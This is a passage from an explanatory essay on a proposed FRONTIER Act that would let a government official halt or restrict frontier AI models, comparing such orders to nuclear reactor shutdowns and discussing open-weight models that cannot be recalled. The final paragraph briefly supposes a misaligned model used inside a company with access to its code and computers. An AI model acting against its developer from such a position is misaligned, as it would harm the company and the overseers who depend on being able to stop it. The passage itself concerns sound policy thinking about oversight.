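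A halt can be partial. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict particular users, purposes or means of access, much as Mythos 5 returned only for vetted institutions. A limited restriction is less disruptive, so it requires less evidence. But it must still reduce the danger, and the precautions at Davis-Besse in 2001 barely did.

The NRC also knew that a reactor in cold shutdown could no longer have the accident it feared. An AI company can switch off a model on its own computers, but if it has released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable hardware can keep running a copy. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and people acting with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. Maldonado therefore thinks the government should evaluate open-weight models before release, and should restrict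 a closed model only after showing that open or foreign models do not already offer the same ability.

This test is sensible if the fear is that outsiders will misuse the model, because they can switch to another one. It works less well for misalignment in a model that a company uses internally, with access to the company's code and computers. Halting that use removes that danger whether or not similar models exist elsewhere, just as shutting down Surry protected the people living nearby even though other reactors with the same error were still running.
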